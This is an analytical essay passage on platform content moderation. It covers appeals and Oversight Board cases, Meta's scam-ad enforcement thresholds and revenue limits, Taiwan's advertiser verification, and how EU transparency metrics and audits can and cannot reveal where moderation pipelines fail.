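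One of those victims was Athenia Rodney, who runs the community group JuneteenthNY. Hackers took over her accounts, and Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to an American regulator and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but Constantin reports that nothing worked until the Times intervened. A European in the same situation could not have used Appeals Centre Europe, because it does not accept disputes about hacked accounts or child abuse material.

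Banned users also cannot appeal to the Oversight Board. The Board reviewed the ban on the account that had threatened the journalist only after Meta referred the case, and it agreed with the ban. More than 750 people sent comments, and many said that Meta had banned them by mistake and that no person seemed to have read their appeals. Satisfied users had little reason to write, so the comments cannot show how common mistaken bans are. The Board recommends that users be able to give written reasons when they appeal, and that human reviewers handle borderline cases first. Without written reasons, an appeal may contain no information that the software didn't already have.

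### Whether reversals improve the system

Defenders of appeals argue that one reversal can prevent many later mistakes if the company uses it to correct a database, rewrite a rule or retrain a model. Successful appeals should be especially useful for training because they identify posts the system got wrong. Defenders can therefore concede that most reversals come late and that few people appeal.

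A case from 2022 suggests that outside review can correct mistakes in image matching that successful appeals leave in place. Meta had put a cartoon in its bank of banned images by mistake, and its software removed every copy it found. Users made 215 appeals, and 98 percent of them succeeded. Yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank, where it could trigger more removals, until the Oversight Board took up the case, as The Verge Today recounts.

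A Board decision can also affect other posts. On the same day as the councillor's case, the Board ordered Meta to remove an AI-generated video that mocked a young Muslim campaigner. In *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), Meta promises to comply within seven days and to act on identical content in the same context where that is technically possible. An altered copy, or a new fake of the same woman, would need another decision.

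The evidence for wider improvement is weaker. In a case the Board decided in 2024, an Instagram user reported a fake nude image of an Indian public figure, and Meta's system closed the report automatically because nobody had reviewed it within 48 hours (ABC News' *Meta's Oversight Board says deepfake policies need update*). Several users later reported a fake video of war damage in Haifa, but Meta did not review it, according to TechSpot. The councillor's reports also went unreviewed in November 2025. The Board looks for cases that expose problems, so these cases do not show how often reports go unreviewed, but they do show that the problem continued after the Board's earlier criticism.

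It is plausible that successful appeals make classifiers more accurate, but no one seems to have published a measurement of this. A company could test it by training two versions of a model, one with the reversed decisions and one without, and comparing their mistakes on new posts.

Regulators can also turn individual cases into general changes. Under the Act, one way a large platform can reduce systemic risks is to follow the decisions of settlement bodies. Appeals Centre Europe has sent the European Commission examples from the three campaign groups, and in August 2025 the Irish regulator told HateAid that its complaint about Meta's reporting channels had become part of a Commission investigation. Regulatory action could eventually force a platform to change its procedures, but it takes much longer than a single appeal.

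For the councillor, the rules mattered as much as the missing review. Constantin (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* that the Board found the rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and made nine recommendations across the two September cases. Meta had to remove the videos and respond to the recommendations within 60 days. However, the Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026) notes that the recommendations are not binding, so Meta's managers decide whether the rules change.

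## The view that safety lies in policy and management

People who locate safety in policy and management argue that rules, budgets and targets limit what every other part of the pipeline can do. Meta's managers, for example, decide whether to change the rules on deepfakes, how many reviewers to hire, which score triggers a removal and whether a person reads an appeal. At OpenAI, staff may recognise a dangerous conversation, but the company's referral criterion determines whether the police hear about it.

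Many regulators have tried to improve moderation by giving users more ways to challenge individual decisions. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues that correcting errors one at a time cannot govern such a large and changing system, and that lawmakers should look at the decisions companies make before any individual case arises. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, Douek models this approach on administrative law rather than the courtroom. An appeal may restore one post without changing a rule that closes every unread report after 48 hours.

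### Accidents in which every part works

*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water. If anything went wrong in the plant, the computer was supposed to sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. It did this when a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, but it had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water. The reactor overheated and released its contents into the air, although no part had failed.

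Some of Meta's advertisements went through a similar process, according to internal documents that the news agency Reuters described in late 2025 (the stories are reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). When software flagged an ad from one of Meta's main Chinese agencies, the ad stayed up until a person had checked it, which could take days or never happen. Even if the software correctly flagged a scam ad and the reviewer correctly removed it, the scammer could already have reached a large audience.

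Leveson calls safety an emergent property, one that arises from how the parts of a system interact. An engineer can test how reliable a valve is, but cannot say whether it is safe without knowing what plant it will go into. On this account, accidents are failures of control, which involves setting limits on what the system may do, enforcing them, and checking whether they hold. Managers and regulators do much of this work, so an investigation that covers only machines and operators will miss part of the cause.

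Safeguards also tend to weaken when a company is trying to save money. Before the gas leak at the Bhopal pesticide plant in India in 1984, the owners had cut refrigeration, maintenance and staff. A worker then left out a metal disk while washing pipes. Leveson thinks that, given the state of the plant, something else would have set off a disaster if the worker had not.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a related argument about language models in *AI safety is not a model property*. A phishing email can look like any message from a colleague with an urgent attachment. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model writing the email has no access to, so the model could avoid helping criminals only by refusing to write ordinary emails. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this argument mainly to deliberate misuse and make an exception for material such as AI-generated child abuse images, which is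 harmful whatever anyone does with it. Their reasoning fits advertisements well, since an ad for concert tickets looks the same whether or not the seller has any tickets.

### Meta's rules for suspected fraudsters

In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 percent of its revenue that year, or $16 billion. Meta told Reuters that this estimate was rough and included many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. It also said the documents presented a selective view of its work against fraud. The documents describe several rules and practices that limited what Meta's software and staff could do.

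| Rule or practice | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95 percent certain of fraud | No specific reply reported |
| Suspected fraudsters below 95 percent paid higher prices for ads | The aim was to make them less competitive. In tests, scam reports fell and ad revenue fell slightly |
| Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some large ones could collect over 500 strikes | No specific reply reported |
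| In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of revenue | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit |
| In 2023, Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of valid user reports about scam messages | No specific reply reported, but Meta said reports of scam ads later fell by 58 percent in 18 months |

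The threshold formula, W/(W + M), shows how the 95 percent rule weighs the cost of a wrongful ban, W, against the cost of missing a fraudster, M. Setting the formula equal to 0.95 gives

0.95(W + M) = W, so 0.95M = 0.05W and W = 19M

The rule therefore treats one wrongful ban as 19 times as bad as one missed fraudster. Suppose the software gives each of 1,000 advertisers a 90 percent chance of being a fraudster, and these estimates are accurate. Then 900 of them are fraudsters and 100 are honest, and the rule lets all 1,000 keep advertising.

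This calculation assumes that Meta's scores were well calibrated. If only three quarters of the advertisers who scored 95 percent were fraudsters, the implied ratio would be 3 to 1. The calculation also assumes that Meta chose the threshold to minimise total cost, but someone may have picked the figure because it sounded cautious.

The higher prices also change the ratio, because suspects who escaped a ban were still penalized. Advertisers bid in auctions to show ads on Facebook, and suspects had to bid more to win. If this prevented half the harm a fraudster would otherwise do, and cost honest suspects little, the 95 percent rule would imply a ratio of 9.5 to 1.

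A high ratio can be reasonable if a ban would close an honest family business. But 19 to 1 is hard to defend if a missed fraudster takes people's savings, and the victims had no say in the figure. A ban costs Meta revenue whether the advertiser is honest or not, while missing a fraudster costs it money only if that leads to fines, lawsuits or the loss of users or other advertisers. According to a document from November 2024, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the highest legal risk, almost certainly more than any settlement with regulators would cost. According to the same document, Meta's leadership decided to act only when regulation was about to force it to. Meta denies that this is its policy.

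### When detection is not the obstacle

Meta's system had already caught an advertiser with 500 strikes 500 times, so poor detection does not explain why the advertiser stayed on the platform so long. Suppose the system catches half of all fraudulent ads. A small advertiser allowed eight strikes could then run about 16 such ads before Meta blocked it, and a large one allowed 500 could run about 1,000. A perfect detector would halve both numbers. Limiting the large advertiser to eight strikes would cut its total from about 1,000 to about 16.

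The two allowances may not be directly comparable, because the figures come from different documents. A company that runs a million honest ads could also collect 500 mistaken strikes. Meta could account for this by counting strikes as a share of ads, and it could still block an advertiser whose ads were mostly fraudulent. In 2024, Meta found that more than half of the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules against deception. Instead of blocking the company, Meta charged it more. Meta says it later cut ties.

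The revenue limit could have had a similar effect. Meta's revenue was about $90 billion in the first half of 2025, so 0.15 percent of it was about $135 million. That is less than 4 percent of the $3.5 billion Meta earned in six months from the riskiest scam ads. Revenue lost from honest ads that the team blocked by mistake also counted toward the limit. If these ads made up half of the lost revenue, a perfectly precise classifier would have let the team block twice as many scams. Beyond that point, finding more fraudsters would not have helped, because banning them would have exceeded the limit.

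Some evidence supports Meta's statement that this was not a hard limit. Its managers planned to reduce the share of revenue from scams and other banned ads from 10.1 percent in 2024 to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025, which they could hardly have expected to achieve if all enforcement together could cost only 0.15 percent of revenue. The limit may have applied to one team, or managers may have been willing to raise it. It probably still affected some decisions, since the manager in charge told staff to be cautious because of "specific revenue guardrails".

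User reports are another case where someone had already found the fraud. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users sent about 100,000 valid reports a week about scammers messaging them. Meta acted correctly on about 4,000. The company hoped to cut the share it wrongly dismissed to 75 percent, which would still have left about 75,000 valid reports a week without a proper response.

A recruiter for the Royal Canadian Air Force experienced this after a hacker took over her Facebook account in October 2024 and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scheme. She estimates that she and her friends sent more than 100 reports. A former army officer who trusted her lost C$40,000, and at least four other military colleagues lost money before Meta took the account down. Meta declined to comment on her case.

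Those who place safety in management would agree with those who place it in human reviewers that Meta needed more reviewers, but would also ask why it had so few. Documents from 2022 and 2023 describe layoffs and a lack of investment in automated scam detection. Safety staff also had to limit their use of Meta's computers while the company spent heavily on virtual reality and AI. Meta says it has since substantially increased the number of people working on scam ads. Its 58 percent fall in user reports of scam ads may reflect that work, but the figure doesn't cover messages, and users may also have stopped reporting because Meta ignored their reports.

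### Scams that broke no rule

In the autumn of 2024, police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. Meta's staff found that only 23 percent of them broke the company's written rules. The rest included fake concert tickets, designer clothes at 80 percent off and job ads from people pretending to work for large technology companies. A presentation at Meta described these as breaking the spirit of the policy but not its letter.

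A perfect classifier and unlimited reviewers would have left those 112 scams up if they followed the rules, and auditors would have marked each decision correct. Meta's estimates of recall and prevalence would also have excluded the scams, since both count only content that breaks a rule. If the police were right, a service could report catching every violation while missing three quarters of the fraud.

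The police chose these examples, so they may have included more borderline cases than a random sample would. But the problem also arose outside Singapore. In April 2025, Meta's staff found that an account claiming to belong to Canada's prime minister had bought $250,000 worth of cryptocurrency scam ads. They noted that Meta's policies at the time would not flag the account. Meta says it removed the ads for other reasons.

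Closing the gap may take more than rewriting the policy. Some shops do sell clothes at 80 percent off, so a rule against offers that are "too good to be true" would harm them. Meta could instead ban the sale of tickets that do not exist, but a reviewer who sees only the ad could not enforce that rule. Managers would also have to pay for someone to check who the seller is.

### The China team

China's government blocks Facebook and Instagram, but Chinese companies can use them to advertise to people abroad. These companies brought Meta $18.4 billion in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19 percent of its revenue from China came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A new team reduced this to 9 percent in the second half of the year. Meta then asked the team to pause its work and later disbanded it. By the middle of 2025, the share from banned ads was back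 up to about 16 percent.

At 2024's level of revenue, annual revenue from banned ads would have fallen from about $3.5 billion to $1.7 billion, then risen to $2.9 billion. This is stronger evidence than a single before-and-after comparison, because the share fell while the team was at work and rose after it stopped. An unrelated cause of the decline would also have had to reverse at about the time the team stopped.

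Around the time it paused the team, Meta also lifted a freeze on verifying new Chinese ad agencies, which it had imposed in 2023 because they did so much harm. The newly verified agencies soon brought in ads worth $240 million a year, half of which broke the rules. That $120 million is less than a tenth of the $1.3 billion rise. Meta reimposed the freeze in late 2024, so these agencies could explain most of the rise only if those already verified then grew very quickly. Meta also shelved other measures that had worked in tests, but Reuters could not establish what they were.

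Banned ads' share of Meta's revenue from China could also have risen because honest companies spent less. In July 2024, the retailers Shein and Temu, which were not the source of the fraud, together spent $17 million a day on Meta's platforms, about a third of that revenue. Yet if both had stopped advertising and banned ads had stayed at $1.7 billion, the share would have risen from 9 percent to only about 14 percent.

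Meta blames persistent criminals for a surge in scams across the internet. It also says user reports of scams on its own platforms fell by half during 2025, so a general surge is less likely to explain the rise in banned Chinese ads. A comparison with advertisers from other countries over the same months would help settle this, but Meta has not published one.

The team's disbanding and the measures Meta shelved with it therefore probably account for much of the rise. Meta says it always meant the team to be temporary, and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not order the team to disband and told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China. Meta says it stopped trying to bring Chinese ads up to the standard of other countries so that staff could work on the most serious harms worldwide. That could be a good reason if those staff prevented more harm elsewhere,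 but Meta has given no figures for what they achieved.

The team must have used both classifiers and reviewers to halve the number of banned ads, so people who locate safety in either can also claim this case. But Meta already had the tools and staff in late 2024, and they had worked. The change was in managers' willingness to keep using them. In May 2025, employees looked at 800 Chinese ad accounts that had run $28 million of banned ads in a month. Most of the money came through agencies with special protection. One employee asked whether Meta would punish those agencies, and another said no because the effect on revenue would be too great. The staff proposed closing only accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the ads. Meta says these figures were not final and that it removed many dozens of accounts.

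### What changed in Taiwan

Taiwan tried to change managers' decisions by raising the cost of missing a fraudster. In 2024, its regulators told Meta to verify the identity of every advertiser and threatened to fine it $180,000 for each scam ad from an unverified advertiser. Meta complied after its staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, so ignoring the rule would cost more than leaving the market.

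In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29 percent in the places that required it. Taiwan's government reports much larger falls, of 96 percent for investment scams and 94 percent for impersonation. The government had also begun to scan ads with its own AI system and opened a website where people could report them, so the falls cannot be attributed to verification alone.

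When Meta could not show an ad in Taiwan, its software showed it more often in other countries, so some of the harm moved there. Anyone who measured scams only in Taiwan would therefore overestimate how much harm the law prevented. Meta's analysts concluded that verification would reduce scams overall only if the company required it everywhere.

Meta estimated that verifying advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion to set up and up to 4.8 percent of its revenue, for a total of up to about $9.9 billion in the first year at 2024 revenue. The company considered announcing such a plan in 2025 but dropped it. It says verification is "not a silver bullet" and that 70 percent of its revenue now comes from advertisers it considers verified.

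The European Union may now change the calculation. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had done too little about scam ads under the Digital Services Act. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk assessments. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. For Meta, that would also have been about $9.9 billion in 2024, though Meta would pay a fine once and lose the revenue from unverified advertisers every year. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to the Associated Press report carried in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

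### When "the whole system" explains nothing

This view can easily become unfalsifiable, and then it doesn't help anyone choose what to change. If a classifier misses a threat, its proponents can blame managers for not buying a better one, and if a tired reviewer makes a mistake, they can blame managers for not hiring more people. If a new language model halves the number of misses, they can credit managers for buying it.

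The broader claim that safety belongs to the whole system can be just as empty. The Berkman Klein Center's *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023) quotes a response to Douek in which the legal scholar Kate Klonick objects that calling some things "systemic" and others not does not amount to systems thinking. Leveson's slides for *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems* similarly call for an approach that is more than "an empty term".

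Leveson warns that investigators who want to assign blame often stop looking for root causes once they reach someone suitable. This applies to managers as well as operators. A company may stop at a careless reviewer, and a person who already dislikes Meta may stop at Zuckerberg. One could go further back, to the investors who expect growth or the governments that let platforms profit from fraud.

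The claim also goes too far if it implies that nobody should try to improve the parts. Blocking known child abuse images, for example, depends far more on a good database than on a theory of management. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements do not help anyone choose between them.

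To be useful, the view must specify a limit on harm, who can enforce it, and what will happen if that person's instructions change. One such prediction is that a better fraud detector will do little good while a limit on lost revenue prevents staff from acting on what it finds. Meta could test this by giving similar teams in two markets the same new detector and raising the limit for only one team. If scams fell equally in both markets, the limit was not the obstacle.

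This view also predicts that harm can rise while every part meets its own target, as the reactor accident and the Singapore examples suggest. To notice this, a company needs a measure of harm that does not depend on its own rules, such as losses that victims report to banks. Britain's payments regulator used such a measure and found that Meta's products played a part in 54 percent of all payment scam losses in 2023.

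The limit should be above zero. In a lawsuit over scam ads, Meta argued that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of protecting users from all misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). That is a fair objection to requiring perfect safety, but not to requiring, say, no more than one scam in every 10,000 ad views and no more than one wrongful ban in every 50 bans.

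Control also depends on accurate information about harm, and companies can interfere with that. Japanese regulators used to search Meta's public ad library to see how many scams they could find. Meta's staff worked out which search terms the regulators used, ran the same searches and deleted the scams that came up. Eventually Meta's staff went four days without finding any. Meta says this wasn't misleading, since ads deleted from the library also disappear from its platforms. The deletions did protect some users, but regulators could no longer use those searches to judge how common scams were elsewhere on the platform.

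A report on moderators and classifiers alone would also miss the effects of ad personalisation, which happens outside the moderation pipeline. Meta's software personalises ads, so a user who clicks on one scam is likely to see more. In October 2026, Rhode Island sued Meta, alleging among other things that its advertising tools helped fraudsters find vulnerable people (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). Meta called the suit unfounded and said it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in the past year (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*). That figure does not cover the ads Meta left up or show who saw them.

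The European Commission suggests changes to almost every part of Meta's system, including advertiser verification, easier reporting, better detection, and more training and resources for reviewers. If Meta made all these changes at once, nobody could tell which had worked. It could instead introduce them at different times in different countries and count scam ads across all its markets, so that it would not mistake a scam's move from France to Brazil for a success.

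## What published figures can show about each component

Outsiders cannot experiment on a platform, so they have to rely on the figures it publishes, but two services with very different problems can publish the same figures. Suppose each removes 100,000 posts in a month. On both, software finds 95 percent of them before any user reports them, 94 percent come down without human review, 90 percent did break a rule, and 0.1 percent of all views on the service fall on violations. On the first service, most of those views go to posts that neither software nor users ever flagged. On the second, the classifier flags the posts immediately, but they collect views for days while they wait for review. The first service needs better detection, and the second needs more reviewers or better routing.

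### The proactive rate

In 2021, Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech was about 97 percent. Later that year, the former employee Frances Haugen leaked internal documents in which staff estimated that the company removed as little as 3 to 5 percent of the hate speech on the service. Facebook replied that this estimate left out other measures, such as showing hateful posts to fewer people.

Both percentages can be accurate because the proactive rate excludes hateful posts that the company doesn't remove. If users publish 100,000 hateful posts and the company removes 5,000, having found 4,850 of those itself, its proactive rate is 97 percent and its recall is 5 percent.

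The proactive rate can rise when moderation gets worse. If this company stopped acting on user reports, it would remove 150 fewer hateful posts and its proactive rate would rise to 100 percent. Poor reporting tools have a similar effect, because a platform's software is more likely to find an ad first if users struggle to report it. Meta says it found 92 percent of the 159 million scam ads it removed in 2025 before anyone reported them. In its preliminary findings of December 2026, the European Commission concluded that millions of scam ads had been seen billions of times in the EU, and that Meta had not given users adequate tools to report them.

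Facebook's leaked estimate is much closer to what an outsider needs, but even a recall of 5 percent does not show which part of the system failed. The classifier may have given most hateful posts low scores, or it may have scored them accurately while Facebook set the removal thresholds so cautiously that the posts stayed online.

TikTok reported a proactive rate of 96.3 percent for hate speech in the second half of 2025. The trade news site Social Media Today also cites a more direct measure of one component from the same report: TikTok reviewed 88.7 percent of user-flagged content within 24 hours. Users reported 30,128 separate items as illegal hate speech in that period. If the same share applied to them, about 3,400 waited more than a day, which would suggest a problem with review capacity or routing. The 88.7 percent figure does not measure how many of the faster reviews were correct.

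### Automation share and precision

TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU between July and December 2025. Social Media Today (2026) reports that automated systems acted on 93.8 percent of "all violating content" without human review. Despite the quoted wording, this figure is a share of TikTok's removals. It does not measure recall, because TikTok can count only the violations it found.

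TikTok also says that 97.6 percent of its automated decisions were correct. That leaves about 2.5 million mistakes among 105 million automatic removals, or nearly 14,000 a day. The meaning of the percentage depends on how TikTok checked. A company can have people re-examine a random sample of removals, or it can count every removal as correct unless the user wins an appeal. The second method produces a much higher figure because few users appeal.

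An automation share is the percentage of removals carried out by software, and it can rise even when software removes less. In the first half of 2026, TikTok's share rose to 94.1 percent of about 104 million removals, according to a later article in Social Media Today (2026), although automatic removals fell by about 7 million. The share rose because removals that involved a person fell by a larger percentage, from about 6.9 million to 6.1 million.

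Comparisons with earlier reports are harder still because the scope of the count has changed. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025 and an accuracy of 99.2 percent. The next report's total of 112 million includes comments for the first time, as Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* (2026) points out. The fourfold rise in removals therefore partly reflects the wider count, and the tripling of the reported error rate may too. Automated systems may make more mistakes with short comments than with videos, which could raise the error rate even if no part of the system had got worse.

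Reinstatements offer a rough check on how often removals are mistaken. Worldwide, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million after further review, according to a press release that Business Cafe published as *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. If the reinstatements were justified and concerned that quarter's removals, at least 4.8 percent of the removals were mistakes, twice the error rate TikTok gives for automated decisions in the EU. Both figures could be correct, since the worldwide one includes human decisions and the EU one includes comments. But a reader who saw only the EU figure would get a more favorable impression of TikTok's accuracy.

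In December 2025, Meta began publishing precision for each app. It reported precision of more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram for the third quarter of that year. It also said that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all content posted. That percentage is small because it is a share of all posts, and nearly all posts are harmless. It could still mean many wrongful removals, since 0.1 percent of 200 billion posts is 200 million.

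Precision and the automation share are both calculated from removed posts, so neither shows recall. Suppose a service removes 100 posts, 90 of which broke a rule. Its recall is 90 percent if it missed another 10 violations, but only 9 percent if it missed 910. In both cases its precision is 90 percent, and if software removed 90 of the 100 posts, its automation share is also 90 percent.

Precision also depends on several parts of the system. Instagram's figure had reached about 92 percent by the middle of 2026. A better model could explain this, but so could a higher threshold, which would also let more violations through.

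An average over all rules can hide a serious problem with one of them. If a service removes 99 million posts as spam with 91 percent precision and 1 million as hate speech with 40 percent precision, its overall precision is still above 90 percent. The 600,000 posts it wrongly removed as hate speech would hardly affect the published figure.

### Who measures prevalence

Prevalence is the most informative of these measures because it includes the posts a service missed. Services estimate it from a labelled sample of views, which has to be large. If 100 of 100,000 sampled views are of violating posts, the estimate is 0.1 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.12 percent from sampling error alone.

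A larger sample reduces this uncertainty, but it cannot correct mistakes in the labels. Let θ be the true prevalence, s the share of violating views that the labellers recognise, and f the share of harmless views that they wrongly mark as violating. Then on average

measured prevalence = sθ + f(1 − θ)

If the true prevalence is 0.1 percent, and labellers recognise 70 percent of violations and wrongly mark 2 in every 10,000 harmless views, the measured prevalence is 0.09 percent. If better training then helps them recognise 95 percent of violations, the measured prevalence rises to 0.115 percent, an increase of more than a quarter, even though users saw the same content.

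In the third quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and of violent content rose on both Facebook and Instagram, and that of bullying rose on Facebook. Meta attributes this largely to changes in reviewer training and workflows that affected how reviewers labelled the samples used to measure prevalence. In the next quarter, the measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent, and Meta gave the same reason for what it called an apparent increase.

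If the explanation is right and the new labels are better, Instagram's earlier figures understated nudity by about a third. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders have no way to check it. Meta could test it by having the newly trained reviewers label an old sample again. If they found about half as much nudity again as the first reviewers had, training would explain the whole increase. A company that published its estimates of s and f would also let outsiders correct the measured figure themselves, since

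θ = (measured prevalence − f) / (s − f)

Human reviewers therefore help measure harm as well as prevent it. If a company cuts its reviewers or gives them less time, its moderation may get worse and it may also be less able to notice the decline. If reviewers and classifiers both fail to recognise a new insult, posts containing it stay up, and reviewers count those in the sample as harmless.

Meta is again changing how it measures prevalence. In March 2026, it said it had begun using AI to help with the measurement and that its next reports would reflect this. In the next report, Meta credited language models with reducing adult nudity on Facebook, but the measurement method changed at around the same time. The reported reduction would overstate the real one if the new tools label less content as nudity than the reviewers did, and understate it if they label more.

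Using the same model for enforcement and measurement would be worse. Suppose a model blocks every violation it recognises during upload, and the violations it misses get 400 of the next million views, so the true prevalence is 0.04 percent. If the company used the same model to label a sample of those views, it would find no violations and report a prevalence of zero. Meta says its experts remain in charge of measuring performance, which could prevent this if they label enough of the sample without seeing the model's answers.

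Even a perfect measurement of prevalence reflects the whole pipeline and much outside it, including what users post and what the service recommends to them. A company could learn more from the same sample, because its records should show, for each harmful view, whether any software had flagged the post, what score it got, whether it was waiting for review, and whether a reviewer had decided to leave it up. The share of harmful views in each of these groups would distinguish a service with poor detection from one with a slow review queue.

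### What European law has made public

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish transparency reports twice a year, and since July 2025 they have had to use a standard format. The reports contain counts of removals, complaints and reversals. They must also include indicators of the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation, but need not report precision, recall or prevalence specifically. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* calls the indicators published so far essentially meaningless.

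Davy, a former user safety data scientist at the design company Canva, uses an example from Meta to show how much an investigator can learn from the counts. In late 2024, Meta's actions against adult nudity roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. Users may have posted more nudity, Meta may have got better at finding it, or it may have begun to remove more innocent pictures. The total number of appeals stayed level, but the number of successful ones more than doubled. This suggests that wrongful removals increased, but nobody can calculate by how much, because many people with a good case never appeal. The overall precision figures that Meta now publishes would not show the size of the increase either, since they combine nudity with every other rule.

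In 2019, a group of experts commissioned by Facebook asked it to publish precision and recall. Facebook answered that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures, although it already used them internally. When the European Commission prepared the Act in 2020, it asked companies which figures they already published. Davy notes that the final list of requirements closely matches the options in that questionnaire. The list is part of the law, so it is hard to change. The two estimates that are perhaps most revealing about what Meta fails to stop, the 5 percent for hate speech and the 10 percent of revenue from scams and banned goods, reached the public through leaks.

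Papaevangelou and Votta's *Trading nuance for scale?* analysed 439 million entries that eight platforms submitted to the Act's public database of moderation decisions over four months in 2023 and 2024. Software made the great majority of the decisions, and 99 percent of them applied across the whole EU. Automated decisions came faster than manual ones, but platforms tend to give people the cases that take longest, so automating those cases might not speed them up.

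Some entries in the database are unreliable. X recorded all of its decisions as manual, while acknowledging in its transparency reports that it used automated tools. The database also lacks language information, so a researcher cannot use it to check whether a platform moderates Slovak more slowly than German. For anyone studying missed harm, its biggest limitation is that it covers only restrictions, so it has no entry for a threat the platform never looked at.

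Counts of reversals are easy to misread because they would also rise if platforms made more mistakes. *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (European Commission, 2026) presents almost 50 million reversals as evidence that users can exercise their rights, but they are also evidence of up to 50 million mistakes.

These problems persist. According to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission met the largest platforms on 2 December 2026 to discuss the quality of their data, the labels they use for different violations, and inconsistencies between the database and the reports. If one platform files a threat under violence and another files it under harassment, comparing their figures for either category will be misleading.

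### What auditors could and could not test

An auditor with access to internal records could check the published figures. The Act requires each of the largest services to hire an independent auditor every year. Zornetta (2026) counts these audits among the Act's most significant innovations because they address the old problem that nobody could verify what platforms disclosed.

In the first round of audits, the auditor found that Meta had misreported suspended accounts and disclosed too little about how it detected content (Scott, 2024, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*). Meta (2024) acknowledged that it also needed to break down its moderation measures by type of violation.

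The second round covered 23 services and produced similar complaints. KPMG, an accounting firm, carries out such audits, and its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) lists published figures that did not match internal data, duplicate entries in the database, and decisions missing from it. Some platforms had not published accuracy figures for their automated systems. Others had published only overall figures, although the Act requires a breakdown by language, and an overall figure can hide poor performance in a less widely used language.

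Auditors sometimes identified a weak component. Platforms must tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. KPMG reports that auditors found significant delays in reporting these cases, too few keywords for detecting threats, and manual sorting that slowed the response. The shortage of keywords is a detection failure, and the slow sorting is a failure of routing or review capacity. Outsiders need this kind of evidence, but it doesn't include an estimate of how many threats each weakness affected.

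The overall verdicts are much less useful. Auditors gave 19 of the 23 services a negative overall opinion, although they gave negative opinions on only 6 percent of the individual duties. Because the duties range from responding to threats to life to making a contact form easy to find, a service could do well on most of them and still leave a great deal of harmful content online.

The auditors also provided the least information about some of the services under the most suspicion. Tech Policy Press' *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* explains that in the first round, Meta's auditor declined to assess most of the company's duties to evaluate and reduce serious risks because the Commission was already investigating them. In the second, Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion for the same reason. X was also under investigation, but its auditor gave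 it a negative overall opinion even though it gave none of the individual duties a negative opinion. These results are therefore more useful for comparing the auditors' policies than for comparing the platforms.

Platforms also help set the standards they are audited against. In its audit report, X (2025) accepts responsibility for interpreting the Act's requirements and developing the benchmarks the auditor uses to test it. A platform that defines a timely review as one within a week can pass even if threats stay up for six days.

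In many of the first audits, auditors mainly checked whether platforms had documented a process for assessing risks and linked each risk to a countermeasure, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). Solarova and colleagues (2026) examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth about AI systems. A more direct test would be to draw random samples of removed posts and of posts left up, have independent reviewers label them, and trace each mistake to the part of the system that made it.

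*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) points out that the newest reports, which platforms began to publish in late 2026, still do not establish whether users are safe. TikTok, for instance, says it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70 percent of them automatically. Without an estimate of how many it missed, readers cannot tell whether it labelled nearly all AI-generated videos or a small fraction. AliExpress, the Chinese online marketplace, is more open about a weakness in detection and says that generative AI has made fake reviews increasingly hard to distinguish from real ones.

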